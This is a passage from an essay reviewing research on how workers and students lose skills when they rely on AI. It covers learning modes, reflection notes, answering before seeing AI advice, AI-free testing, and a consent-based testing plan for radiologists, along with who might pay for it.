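Where no such check exists, the standard usually has to come from people. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges that work independently once a panel of experts has defined good work and calibrated them. A small panel can serve many users, so it matters less whether every overseer is an expert. Somebody still needs enough skill to recalibrate the judges when the work changes and to notice if the panel left something out. As *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues, a system can show that a proposal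 meets every criterion on a list without showing that the list includes what the organisation ought to care about.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) suggests that overseers could keep their skills by deferring to AI only partially. An expert would stay active enough to notice new evidence or a case outside the system's competence, which would keep her in practice. Getting people to do this is difficult, since even legal responsibility did not keep the accountants checking their software's reports.

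Skill loss matters less if even an expert in full practice could not check the AI. Bainbridge pointed out that companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure its decisions are right. She called this an impossible task, because the operator can only judge whether the results are acceptable. If an AI outperforms every human expert at a task, practising that task might do little for oversight, and people would do better to concentrate on what the system should aim for and when to stop it.

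Deciding whether to trust an AI checker takes skill too, and people could also hand that decision to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the argument that losing some mental arithmetic is tolerable because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models could erode a much broader set of abilities, including critical reasoning and judgement. An overseer who had lost those abilities would also be worse at deciding whether to trust the checker.

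## How can AI be deployed so that skill loss is prevented or made visible?

Some ways of deploying AI preserve practice by leaving part of the task to the user. Others give users evidence of their reliance or skill, such as a record of how much help they take or a score on an unaided test. People may need both. The chess students knew they relied on AI too much but kept asking for more help, while a doctor who regularly works without AI may still not know whether her skill is declining.

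### Telling people how much help they take

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of getting people to hand over less of their work to AI. They analysed results from 704 adults in the UK, who practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. About a fifth practised alone. The others had an AI assistant that explained the method when asked for help, but gave the full answer only if they explicitly requested it. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

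Some of the people who had the assistant also got a short note after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and gave them something to think about, such as whether they could have taken the first step themselves. A language model wrote the notes, under instructions not to praise people, blame them or tell them to use AI less.

Others earned points for effort. A correct answer was worth ten points if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

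| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and notes | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and effort points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, notes and effort points | 10% | 64% |

The notes roughly halved the odds that a given person would request the full answer (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no effect). The average share of problems on which people requested it fell less, from about 17% to 12%, partly because most people never requested a full answer with or without notes. The notes also raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51), a gain of about five percentage points on the test. Effort points made people use the assistant less but had no clear effect on requests for full answers or test scores.

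People who practised with AI and got the notes did about as well on the test as people who practised without AI, but no better. There may have been little loss to prevent. People with only the assistant scored about three points lower than people without AI, but the 95% interval runs from ten points lower to five points higher. Having to ask for an answer may have protected them, since fewer than 40% of those with only the assistant ever asked for one.

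The evidence for the notes is weaker than the odds ratios suggest. The intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requesting answers and from 0.98 to 2.33 for solving test problems, so both only just reach 1. The results count as statistically significant because Maier and colleagues had planned to test for effects in only one direction. Some participants may also have taken the notes as a hint to use AI less, despite the instructions to avoid this.

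Before the test, Maier and colleagues also asked people how many of the six problems they would solve alone, a prediction that most studies of learning with AI don't collect. On average, every group underestimated itself, by about half a problem for those with only the assistant and almost one problem for those without AI. Seeing the correct solution after every practice problem probably helped keep their predictions modest, and few workers get such regular feedback.

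The notes did not significantly improve these predictions or how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. They may instead have worked by interrupting a habit. After requesting one full answer, people without notes requested the next one too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for people with notes.

The experiment lasted one session and involved a skill that most adults first learned at school. It can't show whether people would still read such notes after a year, or whether the notes would protect a skill built up over decades.

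### Learning modes and how users get round them

Learning modes such as ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode give hints and ask questions instead of supplying a finished answer. The guided tutor in the Turkish schools worked similarly, and pupils who practised with it did about as well on the exam as pupils who practised without AI.

Two companies have tested their own learning modes. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classes used Guided Learning, Gemini's learning mode, in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other pupils, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

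OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports on over 300 college students who prepared for two exams. Those with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary online resources, but the two groups showed no clear difference in neuroscience.

Neither trial compared a learning mode with an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell whether withholding answers caused their results. An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored seven percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and four points higher a week later. The gains faded among students who had AI write for them, but only 9% of the AI users did this. Students who had used AI estimated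 its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had worked without it overestimated the effect.

A learning mode protects practice only if people stay in it. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students a tutor that withheld solutions unless they pressed a button. Half of them pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press it every time. Time pressure was a common reason. Not all of the students were trying to avoid the work, since some pressed the button out of curiosity and the course staff had told them they were welcome to use it.

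If there is no such button, students can open another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four tutors, and 15% said they had also used another chatbot. Among students whose tutor could see their code but replied only with questions, 23% said this, although the difference could be due to chance. Students rated this tutor the least helpful for completing the tasks. The true share who turned to another chatbot may be higher, because the analysis left out students who never used their assigned tutor.

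Students can also resist the hints while using the tutor. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations and found that students ignored the guidance 49% of the time, reworded their requests to avoid it 21% of the time and asked directly for answers 18% of the time. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics instructor describes building a tutor that was excellent for students who wanted to learn but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could easily open an unrestricted chatbot in another browser tab.

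The pupils in Sierra Leone sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations. They worked in pairs during lessons their teachers had planned, whereas most of the programming students worked in their own time towards a deadline. How well a learning mode works may therefore depend as much on supervision as on its design. Some instructors interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) wanted chatbots to guide students by default, not only when students choose a study mode. This would help students who don't think to switch on a study mode, but it wouldn't stop those determined to get an answer.

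Another option is to teach people how to ask AI for help. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) reports that construction engineering learners who used a structured way of prompting AI scored an average of 18.9 on a later assessment, compared with 15.7 for those who used AI without that structure and 15.4 for those who did not use AI. The benefit appeared mainly on questions that required more than recall.

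Learning modes suit trainees better than working professionals. A hospital needs the diagnosis today, so it can't use a system that withholds the answer from its radiologists until they have worked it out themselves.

### Answering before the AI does

A radiologist can keep practising how to read scans if she records her own reading of each one before the AI system shows its marks. She sees the marks afterwards, so the patient doesn't have to go without the AI's help.

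Researchers first studied this arrangement as a way to stop people from accepting bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

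Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three designs of this general kind did not reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports better results with two well-known brain teasers. The 130 participants averaged 33% without AI, 49% with immediate access to ChatGPT and 67% when invited to answer before using it. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, and those invited to answer first consulted it about twice as often as those with immediate access. They may have done better because they used AI more, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first helps people catch mistakes.

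All of these experiments measured decisions with AI available, not what people could do without it weeks later. Answering first probably preserves some practice, but the experiments did not test this.

Answering first also creates a record of the radiologist's work without AI, if the hospital saves her first readings and later compares them with confirmed diagnoses. She may read less carefully when she knows help is coming, so these readings could understate her skill. The method also doesn't suit every job. A doctor performing a colonoscopy can't inspect the bowel by herself and then repeat the whole examination with AI.

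### Alerts that leave the decision to the user

An alert can mark a decision as important without recommending a choice. For example, a chess program could warn a player that the next move is critical but leave her to find it. The chess-training researchers recommend such alerts in INSEAD Knowledge because they make people slow down without removing the struggle they learn from. Their published study supports letting the system decide when to help, but it does not compare alerts with other kinds of help.

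How much practice an alert preserves depends on what the skill consists of. A chess player who knows that a move matters still has to work out which move to make. But much of a radiologist's skill lies in finding the suspicious area, and if a box is drawn around it, she no longer has to search for it. An alert that only prompted her to look at the scan again would give her more practice, but she would take longer and might still miss the tumour.

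### Scheduled work and tests without AI

An employer can also set aside regular periods of work without AI. This resembles the advice that airline pilots should sometimes fly by hand, and both are less useful if people practise the wrong part of the job. A programmer who writes her own code every Friday but lets AI find the bugs will not get better at finding them.

It is also unclear how much practice is enough. If AI caused the Polish endoscopists' decline, doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI did not prevent it. But the clinics did not design their schedule as training, and doctors who deliberately use AI-free days to practise might do better.

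People cannot judge how they are doing from practice alone, so they also need tests without AI help. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports a small study of statistics students in which those with guided AI help had no consistent advantage in practice scores but had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help. They also averaged 70 on the final exam, while students with unrestricted AI and students without AI both averaged 56, though differences this large could be due to chance.

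Tests have to be comparable to show change over time. If the second test is harder than the first, someone who has lost no skill will appear to have declined. For the trial in Sierra Leone, an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, tested pupils before and after the eight weeks. It used a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty separately from the pupil's ability and puts both sets of results on a common scale. Professional tests could use the same method.

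OpenAI is developing a longer-term measurement system with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. It combines records of how students use ChatGPT with measures of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, taken before, during and after the students have access to ChatGPT. The partners are studying the system with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. If students take some of the tests without help, the results could show whether particular abilities decline, but not whether students notice the decline.

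### A deployment that supports continuing consent

To go on consenting to a possible loss of skill, people need a fair opportunity to find out whether it has happened and the freedom to respond. For the radiologist in the opening example, her hospital could provide both as follows:

1. Before the AI system arrives, she reads 100 archived scans with known diagnoses. She gets 84 right.
2. Every six months, she reads 100 new scans of similar difficulty without the system. She predicts her score first.
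3. An independent tester sends the result to her before anyone else sees it.
4. She and the hospital agree at the start that a drop of ten points or more, confirmed by a second test, will lead to a review of how she uses the system.
5. If that happens, she can choose to cut back. For example, she could read every scan before seeing the AI's marks, or spend a few hours a week on training. The hospital lowers her daily target so that working more slowly does not count against her.

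The prediction in step 2 takes seconds and shows her whether she had noticed any decline.

Agreeing on the threshold in advance matters because losing a skill can change how people judge the loss. The radiologist can still change her mind, but she will have to do so deliberately, with her earlier decision in front of her.

The last step makes this more than a monitoring scheme, because an employee who learns that her skill is fading has no more choice than before if she must keep up the same pace. A freelance translator already has that choice, and could follow a simpler version of the plan by translating a few pages without AI every six months and paying a colleague to mark them.

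The ten-point threshold is based on how much skill the radiologist is willing to lose. To protect patients, the hospital also needs a minimum score below which she should not read scans alone. If she scored below it, the tester would have to tell whoever is responsible for patient safety, and she should know this before she agrees to take part.

### What it would cost

If each scan takes a minute, a test of 100 scans takes an hour and 40 minutes. Two tests a year for 20 radiologists would take about 67 hours altogether, not counting repeat tests. Somebody also has to collect the scans, confirm the diagnoses and make sure each new set is about as difficult as the last.

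Doctors can practise on archived scans without putting patients at risk. If they practise on patients without AI, they may miss growths that they would have found with it. Similarly, a company that turns off its customer-service assistant for a day risks slower and worse replies. Using archived cases, or having people answer before they see the AI's answer, avoids most of these risks, but neither gives doctors practice at handling the instruments in a live procedure.

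Individual scores are also noisy, though less so than results from clinic records. If the radiologist has lost no skill and the scans are equally difficult, the difference between two of her scores will still typically vary by about

√(84 × 16/100 + 84 × 16/100) ≈ 5 points.

She therefore has about a 3% chance of appearing to drop by ten points or more on any one test, and about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in four tests. Requiring a second test to confirm the drop reduces the risk of a false alarm to less than 1% each time, but makes a real loss easier to miss. If her true score has fallen from 84 to 72, one test would show a drop of at least ten points about two-thirds of the time, and two tests in a row would both show it only about half the time. Tests of 400 scans would halve the random variation in her score but take four times as long.

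A manager who sees individual test scores might use them to choose whom to dismiss, even though a five-point difference between two radiologists may be luck. Staff who expect this might secretly use AI during the test, or deliberately do badly on the first test so that they never appear to decline.

Giving the results to the individual first reduces these risks, and the hospital can still learn from group averages. With 20 radiologists, chance would typically shift the average change by only about one point, so the hospital could detect a decline of three or four points without seeing anyone's score. To tell whether the AI system caused the decline, it would need a comparison group that worked without AI. But in a department of three people, an average would reveal too much about each person.

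No study described here has tested the whole plan. The Sierra Leone trial shows that an outside body can test people repeatedly on a common scale, although it tested pupils, not professionals. Maier and colleagues found some evidence that people change how they use AI when they learn what their use means for their practice, but the notes in that study described people's requests for help, not a decline in their scores. The private results, the agreed threshold and the right to cut back come from reasoning about what consent requires. A hospital could test these three features by introducing the full plan in some departments and only the unaided tests in others, then comparing how much skill staff kept and whether they changed how they used AI.

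### Who would pay?

AI companies could provide some of this cheaply, since they already have records of how people use their products. Maier and colleagues suggest that an assistant might tell a student that it has solved five similar maths problems for her that week, and offer her practice on the step she keeps asking it to do. In their experiment, people who got such notes asked for help on 13% fewer problems than people who had only the assistant. A company that earns more from heavier use therefore has a reason to leave the notes out.

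In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to tackle deskilling, especially if that means encouraging people to use AI less. They call for public information campaigns and regulation. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, though a keyword search can miss papers that use other words for it.

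The incentive is stronger in education, where schools buy products that help pupils learn. This gives companies a reason to build and test learning modes, as Google and OpenAI have done. An employer usually buys AI to get more work done. It benefits from its staff's unaided skill only if the AI fails, staff have to catch the AI's mistakes, or the employer later changes systems. The employer may also be reluctant to pay for skills that staff can take to another job.

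Professionals have the most to gain from keeping their skills, but those who pay for their own practice may look slower than colleagues who don't. A licensing body could remove that disadvantage by requiring everyone to take tests of these skills and spreading the cost through membership fees. For work such as diagnosis, where skill loss would harm patients, health services and insurers also have a reason to contribute. Testing could start with the skills people need immediately when a system fails, since testing every skill AI might erode would cost far more than most of those skills are worth.
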